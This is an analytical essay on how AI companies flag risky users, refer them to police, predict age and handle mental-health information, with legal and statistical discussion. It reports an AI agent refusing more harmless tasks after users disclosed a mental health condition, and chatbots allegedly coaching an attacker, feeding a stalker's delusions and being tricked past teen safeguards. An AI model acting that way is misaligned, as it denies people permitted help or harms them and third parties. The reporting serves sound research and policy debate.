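| A request to reconstruct a past mass attack | ChatGPT gives less detail, whoever is asking | The request |
| Warning signs of violence in recent chats | ChatGPT is more careful with information that someone could misuse | Recent behaviour |
| A conversation that fixates on violence or seriously harming someone | ChatGPT can end the chat, and OpenAI may pause the account if this keeps happening | Current behaviour |
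| A predicted age under 18 | ChatGPT withholds practical information about weapons and security systems | The person |

The rule about past attacks requires no judgement about the user, including whether they are dangerous, but it will frustrate some historians and journalists.

The rule about warning signs covers only recent chats, so someone who wrote violent messages during a bad week need not stay labelled for years. But OpenAI doesn't define "recent" or "warning signs", and says it is still working out how to recognise such signs reliably. The rule is based on behaviour if the signs are threats and questions about weapons, but partly on mental state if they include paranoia or despair.

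Ending a chat harms the user much less than a police visit would, so OpenAI can justify it with weaker evidence. A crime novelist might lose a conversation about a murder and have to start again. Pausing the account is more serious than ending a chat, particularly for someone who relies on ChatGPT for work.

### Age prediction

OpenAI's age prediction system already classifies users by a personal trait on a large scale. Constantin reported in October that it now keeps reassessing users as new signals arrive. Those signals may be behavioural, but the system uses them to predict the user's age, and that prediction changes what ChatGPT will tell them.

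Its purpose is to protect teenagers. In *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026), OpenAI argues that teenagers should be able to use AI with protections suited to their age. It estimates that in a given week, nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, building skills or productivity.

Predicting age is also much easier than predicting violence, because teenagers are far more common than attackers. Suppose 10% of users are under 18, and the system recognises 90% of them but mistakes 5% of adults for teenagers. Out of every 1,000 users, it would move 90 teenagers and 45 adults to the restricted version, so two-thirds of the people it moved would be teenagers. If one in a million users were an attacker, a system with the same error rates would flag about 56,000 harmless people for each attacker it caught.

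Under the October plans, OpenAI is working to give users it predicts are under 18 the same cautious treatment as users whose chats show warning signs of violence. A 15-year-old with an innocent question about alarm systems might then get much the same answer as a man who has been fantasising about killing his boss. But only the man has given OpenAI a reason to consider a ban or a police report. Using age would be much more troubling if OpenAI counted it towards a police referral on the grounds that many school shooters are young, though the company does not describe doing this.

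A system that looks for teenagers also has to assess every adult. OpenAI acknowledges that this conflicts with privacy, but Tech Policy Press' *Teen safety is the price of admission for OpenAI and its peers* questions whether the conflict has to be as sharp as the company suggests.

There is little public evidence on how well the protections work. Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, supported a separate experience for minors but asked OpenAI for proof that the protections work as promised. In November 2026, the nonprofit Center for Countering Digital Harm tested ChatGPT with simulated child users and judged 41% of its responses harmful, rising to 82% when testers used simple tricks to bypass the safeguards. OpenAI also failed to send parents the promised alerts in almost all cases where a child seemed to be in crisis, according to Newsroom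 America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). Oregon sued the company the same month, alleging that it endangered children and misled parents.

The centre campaigns on this issue, and its earlier research is helping Oregon's case, so it isn't neutral. The headline figures also don't show which step failed. The system may have taken the simulated children for adults, missed their distress, or flagged it to reviewers who didn't act. Still, sending almost no alerts would be a serious failure at a simpler task than predicting violence, since the simulated children expressed their distress in the chat.

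### How many police referrals were right?

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or over two a day. If it still had the 800 million weekly users reported in October 2025, that is about one referral for every four million users. In August, 凤凰网 described such reports by the company as still rare. They are rare relative to the number of users, but OpenAI clearly makes far more of them than reach the news. The Claude case in September was at least the third such conversation to reach the police since August (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*).

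The October post doesn't show how many of the 200 referrals proved unfounded. It also omits the countries involved, the kinds of threat, the number of arrests and any figure for an earlier quarter, as Rijo points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). OpenAI says the referrals "are making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". That could be true whether the police found a real danger in 150 of the cases or in ten.

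One of the two examples OpenAI gave is disputed. According to Rijo, police in Brazil arrested a 36-year-old farmer because of two months of chats in which he had allegedly planned to kill his young son and attack officers. They held him for 54 days, then released him in August with an electronic tag and a ban on approaching the boy. His lawyer denies his guilt and complains that OpenAI gave investigators his messages but not ChatGPT's replies.

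The Florida analyst's file also contained only his side of the conversation. Without the chatbot's replies, it is harder to tell a plan from fiction, or to see whether the chatbot suggested an idea the user then took up. Someone who types "yes, with a knife" could be answering a question about a story's plot.

OpenAI may not know how many of its referrals to police were unfounded, because police may not report back. Even if they did, it isn't always possible to tell a false alarm from an attack that a police visit prevented. Police could still record simpler facts, such as whether the user had a weapon, had contacted the supposed victim or was writing fiction.

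Missed cases are even harder to count. A company may learn of them only when someone attacks, as in Tumbler Ridge, or when a victim complains. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a lawsuit in which the plaintiff alleges that the chatbot fed a stalker's delusions. OpenAI said it was reviewing the complaint and had identified and suspended the relevant accounts.

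OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, and another every six months after that. It has promised anonymised examples and "relevant data" but has not committed to publishing the number of bans, the error rate of age prediction or the outcomes of police referrals.

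## What do false alarms cost, and what does the law allow?

A user who is wrongly flagged may only get a vague answer, or may have armed police come to their home. The company chooses how to respond to a flag, so it largely decides how much harm its mistakes do. American law leaves that choice mostly to the company. European law restricts it more, but it's not yet clear exactly how much.

### From a vague answer to a hospital ward

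The mildest response to a flagged user is a more guarded answer. This does little harm to a novelist who asks how a burglar would get past an alarm, gets generalities and looks it up elsewhere. The harm grows if the caution persists across conversations. Someone who once mentioned having schizophrenia, and now gets a crisis-line number in reply to half their questions, receives worse service than other customers because they were honest about an illness.

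Losing an account does more harm, because users can lose saved work and some lonely people can lose their main confidant. Users can appeal, but it is harder to prove that they aren't dangerous than to show that a single message was a joke.

Human review does some harm even when the reviewer dismisses the flag, because a stranger has read something the user thought was private. Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, treat human review as a separate step that needs its own justification. The user wrote to get an answer, but an employee reads the message to decide whether to call the police. The employee also learns about relatives and friends who may never have used the service.

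A police visit is much harder to undo. In the United States, officers making a "wellness check" on someone who may be suicidal can enter a home without a warrant, according to a presentation published by the National Academies. It lists detention, forced hospital care, forced medication and an increased risk of suicide among the possible results. It also notes a lack of data on safety and outcomes, so nobody knows how common these harms are. A visit about a threat to other people may well be more dangerous than a wellness check, because the officers have reason to expect a weapon.

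A flag can quickly lead to hospitalisation. In 2018 a Facebook employee in Texas reportedly alerted Indian police to a 21-year-old man who had posted a suicide note. According to *AI-based Suicide Alerts and Self-harm Surveillance*, officers reportedly went to his home, with the legal power to authorise psychiatric intervention against his will. The alarm may have been justified in his case, but for someone who didn't need treatment, the same events would mean losing their liberty because of a post.

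### What Facebook learned about suicide alerts

Facebook has run a similar system since at least 2017, when it began expanding its use of software to find posts and live videos by people who might be suicidal. The software searched for words and phrases associated with suicidal thoughts and sorted posts by risk (Petrie-Flom Center, 2018). Staff reviewed the worrying ones and could contact the police. Facebook reported in *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* (2017) that the cases its software marked as urgent reached local authorities twice as quickly as others.

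Reviewers could not use early versions of Facebook's suicide-detection software because it raised too many false alarms. Facebook (2018) gave the example of someone who writes "I have so much homework I want to kill myself", which a person would recognise as a complaint about homework. The engineers also had few genuine cases with which to train the software to tell the difference.

By the end of 2018, Facebook's chief executive said the company had helped emergency services reach about 3,500 people in a year. The Advisory Board (2019) reported that figure and described a New York Times review of police reports, which suggested that Facebook's system for predicting suicide risk did not always work as intended. The review covered only four reports, too few to show how often the system failed. Facebook refused to disclose the system's accuracy, according to MPR News' *Facebook increasingly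 reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* (2018). According to New Atlas, Facebook also said it did not track what happened after it called the emergency services. There is therefore no public record of how many visits were needed or how many did harm.

Researchers Ian Barnett and John Torous argued that Facebook was in effect doing medical research and should follow the same ethical rules, including informed consent. American law did not generally require this. Internet companies mostly fall outside HIPAA, the federal medical privacy law, and outside the rules on research with human subjects.

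Facebook also had an easier task than a company that scans private chats for violence, because it wanted to help the people it flagged, and many of them had written their posts for others to see.

### Do people say less when someone may be watching?

If people expect a chatbot to report them, some will stop confiding in it. Cheon and colleagues cite no study that measured this effect when AI companies report users to the police, and rely on comparisons instead.

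Several studies of how people respond to monitoring concern government surveillance. After Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American surveillance in 2013, people viewed privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles less and made fewer Google searches for terms they thought might attract the government's attention. In a later survey, most respondents said that knowing the government monitored online activity would make them more careful about what they searched for. The first two findings are stronger because they concern what people did, not what they said they would do. But reading about terrorism on Wikipedia is very different from telling someone that you want to die.

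Research on therapy is a closer comparison. A 2019 study cited by Cheon and colleagues found that fear of forced intervention can lead people to hide suicidal thoughts from their clinicians. Chatbot users have the same reason to hide these thoughts, and less reason to trust the company, which has no professional duty of confidentiality.

If users kept quiet for fear of being reported, some would lose a source of help, and the classifier would become less useful. OpenAI learned about the Florida analyst's plan to kill his former girlfriend only because he typed it. But the same fear could also keep would-be attackers from using chatbots to plan, which would be a real benefit. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

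### The cost of missing an attack

OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account without telling the police, and eight people later died. Hardly any false alarm does as much harm as a missed attack, which leaves bereaved families, injured survivors and a frightened town. Critics of profiling who count only the people wrongly flagged leave out that harm.

Still, a missed attack is a reason to fault a company's decision only if a different decision would probably have prevented it. A police visit months before the attack might not have stopped it.

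Failing to report a dangerous user may also hurt a company much more than reporting a harmless one. The province of British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026 over the shooting (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). A person whom a company wrongly reports may never learn why the police came, because none of the six companies Cheon and colleagues studied states that it tells users afterwards. A company that considers only its own interests therefore has a reason to report too many people.

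### When is acting worth it?

Doctors face a similar choice when they must decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published a rule for this in 1975. Let *p* be the chance that a flagged user really will cause harm, *B* the benefit of acting when the flag is right, and *C* the cost of acting when it is wrong. Acting gains *pB* on average and loses (1 − *p*)*C*. The gain is larger than the loss when

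*p* > *C* / (*C* + *B*)

If acting on a false alarm would do as much damage as acting on a correct one would prevent, the company should act only when harm is more likely than not. If acting on a correct alarm would prevent 99 times as much damage as acting on a false one would do, a 1% chance of harm is enough.

The benefit of a response depends on how often it prevents an attack. Suppose, for illustration, that preventing one attack does as much good as 1,000 unneeded police visits do harm, and that a visit prevents one attack in five. Suppose also that a guarded answer does a thousandth of the harm of an unneeded visit but prevents only one attack in 100. In the table, one point is the harm done by one unneeded guarded answer.

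| Response | Cost if wrong | Benefit if right | Act if the chance of an attack is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| A more guarded answer | 1 | 1% of 1,000,000 = 10,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| A police visit | 1,000 | 20% of 1,000,000 = 200,000 | about 1 in 200 |

In the earlier example of 100 attackers among 100 million users, a user with a psychiatric diagnosis had about a 1 in 625,000 chance of being an attacker. That chance would have to be about 60 times higher to justify the guarded answer and 3,100 times higher to justify the police visit. If police visited everyone with a diagnosis, they would make about 25 million unneeded visits to prevent eight attacks.

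Specific conduct easily meets the threshold for a visit. The imagined user who threatened a named person and asked how to get past the guards had a 9% chance of attacking, 18 times that threshold.

### If the attack would be a massacre

The limit of 1,000 unneeded police visits to prevent one massacre is a judgment, and a defender of profiling could fairly argue that it is far too low. If preventing an attack were worth 100,000 unneeded visits, the risk needed to justify a visit would fall to about 1 in 20,000. The risk implied by a diagnosis alone would still be about 30 times too low.

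For the guarded answer, though, the threshold would fall to one in a million, and a diagnosis would be enough to meet it. Profiling looks most defensible here, because even a weak sign can justify a little extra care when the response is mild and the possible harm is enormous.

But the weaker the evidence a company is willing to act on, the less difference the diagnosis makes. Users without the diagnosis have about a 1 in 1.25 million chance of being attackers, half the chance for users with it. Acting on the diagnosis makes sense only if the benefit of correctly flagging an attacker is between 625,000 and 1.25 million times the harm of wrongly flagging someone else. Below that range the company should leave both groups alone, and above it the company should treat both with the same suspicion.

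More harmful attacks also tend to be less likely. An attack with an engineered virus could kill far more people than a shooting, but far fewer people could carry one out. If such attackers were a thousand times rarer, each attack would have to do a thousand times more harm for the expected harm to be the same. A company can also refuse to give anyone instructions for making a virus. Most users would lose nothing, and the company wouldn't have to guess about their minds.

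Police visits at this scale could also kill people. If 1 in 625,000 of the people visited would otherwise carry out an attack, and visits prevented one in five of those attacks, the police would make about 3.1 million visits for each attack prevented. If one visit in 100,000 ended in a death (an invented rate), those visits would lead to 31 deaths, more than most of the attacks they were meant to stop.

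The rule also has a moral weakness, because it adds up harms and benefits without regard to who receives them. With profiling, people with mental illness would suffer nearly all the harm so that everyone could be slightly safer. Someone who thinks this is unjust can reject profiling even where its total benefits outweigh its total harms.

### Does the EU ban crime prediction by AI companies?

Article 5(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that estimate "the risk of a natural person committing a criminal offence" when the assessment is "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on that person's "personality traits and characteristics". The ban covers selling such a system, putting it into service for that purpose and using it, as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

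The same article exempts AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime. According to the paraphrase in the *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, that assessment must be "already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to that activity".

The ban applies only to predictions based "solely" on profiling or personality traits. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports the Commission's view that any other elements must be real, substantial and meaningful. On that view, a company could not escape the ban by adding a token input, such as the age of the account, to a personality score. A classifier that relied mostly on requests for weapons and a victim's address would probably meet the Commission's test.

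A system that analyses behaviour rather than traits may still count as profiling, because the Act takes its definition from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which includes automated analysis of a person's behaviour. The exception may not apply either, because it requires a human assessment already based on facts about a crime, whereas a user-risk classifier picks people out of millions before anyone has looked at them.

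It is unsettled whether the ban applies to an AI company that scores its own users. The Commission considers that it can apply to private companies when the law gives them public powers, when the police ask them to act on the police's behalf, and when they must assess the risk of crime to meet a legal duty, as banks do for money laundering. A company that profiles customers to protect its own business and safety falls outside the ban if it does not aim to predict "a specific criminal offence".

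If an AI company's score estimates which users will commit murder, and high scores lead to police reports, its purpose looks much like the one the Act prohibits, though the company could argue that it scores users to keep its service safe. A law that required AI companies to screen users for violence would strengthen the case for applying the ban. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, as eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains, so the courts will ultimately decide. A company that violates the ban could be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

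The prohibition on social scoring in Article 5(1)(c) may matter more, and it clearly covers private companies. It applies when people are scored on their social behaviour or on "known, inferred or predicted personal or personality characteristics" and the score leads to certain kinds of unfair treatment. The Commission allows online platforms to profile users for safety if the data are relevant and the consequences are proportionate to the user's misbehaviour. Banning someone for an inferred illness would be hard to defend on those terms, because the user has not misbehaved. The Commission's examples of prohibited practices include a public agency using parents' mental health and unemployment, along with minor lapses such as traffic fines, to decide which families to inspect.

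### European rules on health data and automated decisions

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing health data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or a substantial public interest set out in law. A company's "legitimate interest" in running a safe service can justify using ordinary data, but it is not one of the exceptions for health data.

A diagnosis guessed from chats probably counts as health data under EU law. In a 2022 case about officials' declarations of interests, the EU's Court of Justice held that information that reveals something sensitive only indirectly still gets the stronger protection given to sensitive data. The ruling's consequences are less clear for a chatbot company whose users mention their illnesses unprompted, because the company can hardly operate without processing those messages. Deliberately labeling users "mentally ill" would be much harder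 to justify than storing their conversations. Facebook kept its suicide detection out of the EU, citing the restrictions on collecting personal health details.

Helping the police may not be enough to justify a company's use of personal data. In 2024 the Dutch data-protection authority fined Clearview AI more than €30 million over its face-recognition database, which the company had built from online photographs. Clearview had pointed to the interests of law-enforcement agencies that might use the database, but the regulator held that fighting crime was not a legitimate interest that Clearview could claim on their behalf. An AI company could still rely on its own interest in preventing abuse of its service, at least for ordinary data.

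Article 22 covers fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows them only in limited circumstances, such as when the person explicitly consents, and generally gives the person the right to human intervention and to contest the decision. The rules are stricter when the decision relies on health data. Ending one chat probably isn't significant enough to count, but a police report probably is. Pausing an account someone needs for work falls somewhere in between.

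Adding a human reviewer doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient relies heavily on it. A reviewer who confirms nearly every high score might therefore not count as real human involvement.

### American law on disability and disclosure

The Americans with Disabilities Act prohibits businesses that serve the public from discriminating against people with disabilities. It covers mental illnesses that substantially limit a person's life. It also protects people whom others regard as having such a condition, so it could protect users whom a classifier wrongly labels as having one.

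The law does not force a business to serve someone who poses a "direct threat" to others. But federal regulations require the business to assess how likely, severe and lasting the risk is in each individual case, and to base its safety rules on actual risks rather than stereotypes about disabled people. A score that rose simply because a user had bipolar disorder would fit badly with that standard.

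It is uncertain whether the Americans with Disabilities Act applies to chatbots. Some federal courts apply it to businesses that exist only online, while others, including the appeals court that covers California, require a connection to a physical place. California's own Unruh Civil Rights Act covers businesses of every kind, and in 2019 the state's Supreme Court allowed a suit under it against an online payment company. It is unclear how either law treats a risk score based on someone's chats.

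Federal law is more permissive about telling the police. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars providers from handing over the contents of private communications, but a provider may give them to the authorities if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. The Act doesn't require such a report, whereas companies must report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know about it.

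Congress wrote these rules with services like email in mind, and Cheon and colleagues leave open whether the rules apply directly to AI chatbots. If they do, a company would struggle to justify a report based on a diagnosis alone, because a 1 in 625,000 chance of an attack is hard to call an emergency.

Therapists have a stronger duty. In *Tarasoff* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim when a patient presents a serious danger of violence. A later California statute applies when the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. Under either rule, a diagnosis alone does not trigger the duty, even when the therapist has examined the patient.

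The legal scholar Anat Lior has proposed that AI companies could owe a similar but narrow duty, which courts would decide case by case. The comparison is limited because a therapist knows the patient and has clinical training, while a company may have only a few typed messages from someone it has never met. American courts have not settled whether the duty extends to AI companies.

### Canada after Tumbler Ridge

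Canada's proposed Safe Social Media Act, Bill C-34, would create a Digital Safety Commission and place duties on large chatbot services. The text published by Parliament does not require companies to search proactively for harmful content, and it does not require chatbot operators to report violent threats to the police.

Instead, the new commission would have to issue guidelines on when a company should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. The guidelines would cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person, which is a low threshold. The commission would have to consider privacy, equality and freedom of expression when writing them. Companies would also have to disclose how many police reports they made and their criteria for making them, if they have any. The published version of these disclosures must leave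 out the circumstances of each report.

The bill has much firmer rules for mild responses. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to seriously hurt someone, the chatbot must immediately stop the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service where they can reach a human. Because this rule depends on what the user expresses, a company would not need to infer an illness. A wrong flag would usually just interrupt the conversation, though even that may discourage people who want to talk about suicidal feelings without being redirected.

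Some critics think the bill would lead to too many police reports. *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an opinion article in the Epoch Times, argues that companies will take the disclosure requirement as encouragement to hand over private chats that the police would otherwise need a judge's permission to read. The bill would only require companies to describe criteria they already have, but a company that fears another Tumbler Ridge might well react that way.

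Others want tougher measures. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted (The Canadian Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026). In September she asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make someone accountable for AI (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). Later that month, after media reports suggested that ChatGPT had coached the attacker, Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn. Karadeglija (2026) wrote in *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* that it wasn't clear whether he meant Bill C-34 or a new law.

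The bill's final rules could still change. By 5 December 2026, a parliamentary committee had one day of public testimony left and planned to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

### Eight conditions for telling the police

Because there are so few binding rules, users have to rely on what companies publish. In October 2026, Cheon and colleagues collected policies from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI and compared 27 documents against eight criteria for a justified police referral. They based the criteria partly on American laws that let therapists, doctors and communications providers break confidentiality to prevent serious harm.

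| Criterion | What it asks | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Is there a risk of serious harm to life or physical safety? | Required |
| Imminence | Is the harm about to happen? | Expected, with narrow exceptions |
| Identifiable target | Is it apparent which person, place or group is at risk? | Expected, with narrow exceptions |
| Judgement | Does a human decide, from facts in the conversation and using factors published in advance? | Required |
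| Recipient | Do the police receive only cases of risk to others, and not self-harm? | Recommended |
| Minimal information | Does the company disclose what types of information it shares, and share only what is necessary? | Required |
| Later use | Does the state separately control the use of the chat to punish its author? | Recommended, for the state |
| Notice | Does the company explain its criteria and procedures in advance, and tell the user about the report once the danger has passed? | Advance notice required, later notice recommended |

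None of the eight mentions mental illness, but if the decision to report is based on facts in the conversation, a diagnosis would rarely justify a report. A user who mentions having bipolar disorder, for example, has revealed nothing about an attack.

The exceptions matter because a real attacker may not reveal a date or a victim. Cheon and colleagues would allow a report without those details if the conversation shows concrete preparation, such as obtaining a weapon, and a person has confirmed both an intent to attack and a realistic ability to do it. They worry that OpenAI's looser criteria since Tumbler Ridge may lead the company to report people for what they might do instead of for plans they have revealed. Their own exception could miss an attacker who never mentions preparing.

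OpenAI came closest to meeting the criteria. It was the only company to limit referrals to imminent risks to life or physical safety, to state that humans decide, and to restrict police reports to cases involving danger to others. In August 2025, it said it was not currently referring self-harm cases to the police. But its privacy policy allows it to share data with governments for broader purposes, including protecting rights and property. Cheon and colleagues gave priority to the narrower safety notice. If the privacy policy takes priority, no company has limited its referrals to imminent risks to life or physical safety.

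Only Microsoft said that it limits how much information it passes on. Google and xAI did not say that the police might receive the information. No company required an identifiable target, disclosed exactly which facts lead to a report, or promised to tell users afterwards.

These findings describe what companies publish, which may be looser or stricter than what they do. Three of the paper's authors did the scoring and all agreed on 41 of 48 judgements, which shows that they applied the criteria consistently but not that the criteria are right. Several of the criteria, such as keeping self-harm cases away from the police, are the authors' own proposals. Companies might object that publishing the facts they base decisions on would teach attackers what to leave out. Cheon and colleagues propose that companies publish factors such as target, means and timing but keep the detection method secret,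 because those factors reveal little that a careful attacker couldn't guess.

Their proposal on later use is directly relevant to the case of the Florida woman who allegedly told Claude she would attack a sheriff's office. They argue that even if Anthropic was right to warn the police, a court should separately review any attempt to punish her for the conversation itself. Some laws on threats apply only to words that the author sent to another person or that another person could see. Courts have not yet settled whether a message typed to a chatbot meets that condition.

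## How should a user-risk classifier treat psychological information?

A company building a user-risk classifier has four main options. It can use traits such as diagnoses as inputs, exclude them, use signs of acute distress only to offer help, or let trained reviewers see psychological information once a user's conduct has raised concern. The last two fit the evidence best, and a company can combine them. Both work only if traits stay out of the automated score, and deleting a field from a database is not enough to keep them out.

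### Traits as inputs

The best argument for using traits is that even a weak sign carries some information. If staff can investigate only a fixed number of accounts, they should find slightly more attackers when the ranking includes a weak sign. A trait could also protect some users. Bleak language may be normal for someone with depression, and a model with that information might give the person a lower risk score. Engineers can also measure how much weight the model gives a trait when it is an explicit input.

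But these benefits depend on data that companies don't have. They would have to guess most diagnoses from chats, and even a perfect list of diagnoses would flag about 625,000 harmless people for each attacker. There are also too few known attackers to show which combinations of illness and conduct matter.

### Excluding traits

A risk score that ignores psychological traits relies on evidence that a reviewer can check and a user can dispute. It is also almost as accurate as a score that includes them, because these traits are weak predictors of misuse.

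The main objection to excluding mental-health content is that users sometimes describe a symptom and a threat in the same sentence. If a user writes that voices are ordering him to kill his neighbour tonight, a filter that removes all such content would delete the threat along with the symptom. Companies should therefore exclude labels and trait scores, such as "psychotic" or "low agreeableness", but keep what the user wrote about hurting someone.

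### Distress as a reason to help

A company can offer help to everyone in distress without deciding which of them are dangerous, and offering a helpline number to someone who doesn't need it usually does little harm.

Support for distressed users is hard to keep separate from the search for dangerous ones. Staff who assess threats will want to see the distress flags, especially after an attack that the flags might have helped to prevent. Strict separation could also hide urgent information from them. One workable rule is to send the threat team every explicit threat, whatever else the message contains, but never a distress flag alone.

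Testing such a system can also intrude on privacy if staff read the conversations it flags. Akpinar and colleagues suggest testing detectors on artificial conversations and outside datasets before release, which would reduce the need to read real users' chats. But artificial users may not write like real people in distress, so a detector could pass those tests and still miss real users who are in distress.

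### Psychological information for reviewers

Threat assessors already ask about mental health once someone's conduct has raised concern, because the answers can show how urgent a threat is and what kind of response would help.

A label such as "schizophrenia" could bias how a reviewer interprets everything else they read. Training may reduce this effect, but nobody has shown that training eliminates the bias in AI companies' review teams.

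A better safeguard is to have reviewers record a judgement based on conduct alone before they open the psychological information, then record whether it changed that judgement and why. The company could later count how often the information changed a decision and how often the change was right. If the information mostly turned correct dismissals into mistaken referrals, the company would have good reason to stop showing it.

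### What a diagnosis adds after two stages

In the earlier example, 100 of 100 million users are future attackers. Suppose a behavioural screen flags 90 of them, along with about 100,000 harmless people. Trained reviewers then read all the flagged accounts and refer 80% of the flagged attackers and 1% of the harmless people to the police. Of the roughly 1,072 people referred, 72 are attackers, or 6.7%.

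Now suppose the reviewers also know who has a psychiatric diagnosis. As before, 40% of attackers and 25% of other people have one.

| People referred | Attackers | Harmless people | Share who are attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 72 | 1,000 | 6.7% |
| With a diagnosis | 28.8 | 250 | 10.3% |
| Without a diagnosis | 43.2 | 750 | 5.4% |

A diagnosis nearly doubles the chance that a referred person is an attacker. But if the company required a diagnosis before making a referral, it would fail to refer 60% of the attackers its reviewers had found.

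The difference also might not change any decision. With the costs assumed earlier, a police visit is worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above about 0.5%. Both groups are well above that, so the police should visit everyone. The diagnosis would matter only if the threshold lay between 5.4% and 10.3%, or if the police couldn't visit everyone. If they had time for 279 visits, they would reach about 29 attackers by choosing people with a diagnosis, compared with 19 by choosing at random.

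That gain is the best case for using a diagnosis at this stage, and it assumes the company knows who has one. If the company relied on a detector as accurate as the one Sehgal and colleagues built for depression, a positive result would raise the chance only from 6.7% to 7.1%.

The screening and review rates are assumptions, and the calculation treats the errors at each step as independent. In practice, if the screen wrongly flags a violent short story, the reviewer may too. If reviewers referred 10% of the harmless people instead of 1%, only 72 of 10,072 referrals (0.7%) would be correct. A company would therefore gain far more from better reviewing than from adding a diagnosis.

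### Why deleting a trait may not remove it

A model that reads chats can learn stand-ins for mental illness, such as the names of psychiatric drugs, a confessional writing style or frequent late-night use. If these were more common in accounts the company banned, the model may raise the risk score of anyone who shows them.

Content filters already mistake some harmless mental-health language for harmful content. *Moderating Harm* (2025) compared how language models judged YouTube comments. GPT's false alarms often involved emotional or mental-health language that human reviewers considered harmless, and Gemini frequently flagged comments about mental health or personal change. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for moderation models, gives an example of a harmless personal disclosure that a model flagged as unsafe. On average, the general-purpose models it tested wrongly flagged 33% of harmless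 items. Specialised safety models raised fewer false alarms, but some missed more harmful content.

Training data can make the problem worse. Suppose engineers train a classifier on 500 accounts of known attackers and 500 ordinary accounts, and that 40% of the attackers and 25% of the ordinary users have a diagnosis. Attackers would make up 62% of the accounts with a diagnosis and 44% of those without. If one in a million real users is an attacker, the corresponding rates are only 1.6 and 0.8 in a million. A model trained on this set could easily learn to treat signs of illness as important.

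Engineers can try to erase a trait from the numbers a model uses to represent a text or an image. One method, LEACE, adjusts these numbers so that people with the trait and people without it have the same averages. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it on celebrity photographs and chest X-rays. With the X-rays, the goal was to detect a collapsed lung while hiding whether the patient had a chest tube. After the erasure, an attacker could still detect the tube when comparing patients with the same diagnosis.

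He and colleagues also prove that erasure involves an unavoidable conflict whenever the trait and the outcome are associated. Suppose a risk score averages 60 for people who misuse AI and 10 for everyone else, whether or not they have a diagnosis. If 20% of users with a diagnosis misuse AI and 10% of other users do, the two groups' average scores are 20 and 15. The gap comes from

(60 − 10) × (20% − 10%) = 5 points

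The gap between the groups' average scores disappears if the score stops separating misusers from harmless people, or if the trait is unrelated to misuse. Otherwise, engineers could make the averages match only by scoring people with a diagnosis differently from others who behave the same way. A sensible goal is therefore to treat people with the same conduct equally, even if the groups' averages differ.

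The proof applies to any kind of data, but the experiments used images, so they don't show how much of a trait would remain in a classifier that reads chats. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) offers some evidence from text. Telling a language model to be neutral did not stop simple tests from recovering a sensitive attribute from its internal representations. After a removal technique was used, a flexible test identified the right one of five categories 21.2% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Erasure can therefore remove most of a trait, but a company has to check whether it did so in its own classifier.

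### How to test for stand-ins

The most direct check is to try to recover the trait from the classifier's scores and internal representations. Testers should use data from people who weren't included in the erasure. LEACE is designed so that a linear test finds nothing in the data used to fit it, so a pass on that data proves little. Testers should also try more flexible models, and test people who committed misuse separately from people who didn't, because a pooled test can miss a trait that is still visible within each group.

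Testers can also change only the trait. Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, did this with AI agents, which carry out tasks using software tools. Each agent attempted the same 176 tasks under three conditions: with no information about the user, with a bland biography, and with the same biography plus the sentence "I have a mental health condition."

Claude Opus 4.5 refused 27.8% of the harmless tasks with no biography, 38.1% with the biography alone and 46.0% with the biography and the disclosure. The disclosure therefore raised the refusal rate by about eight percentage points. Measuring from the rate with no biography would make its effect look more than twice as large, because that difference includes the effect of the biography itself.

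The effects varied between models, and many were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In a smaller test of three models, mentioning a physical disability or a chronic illness did not consistently have the same effect, so the models may have been reacting to mental health in particular. Yildirim tested agents from late 2025 rather than risk classifiers, but the same method would work on a classifier. A company could add the sentence to thousands of test accounts and count how many cross the threshold for review.

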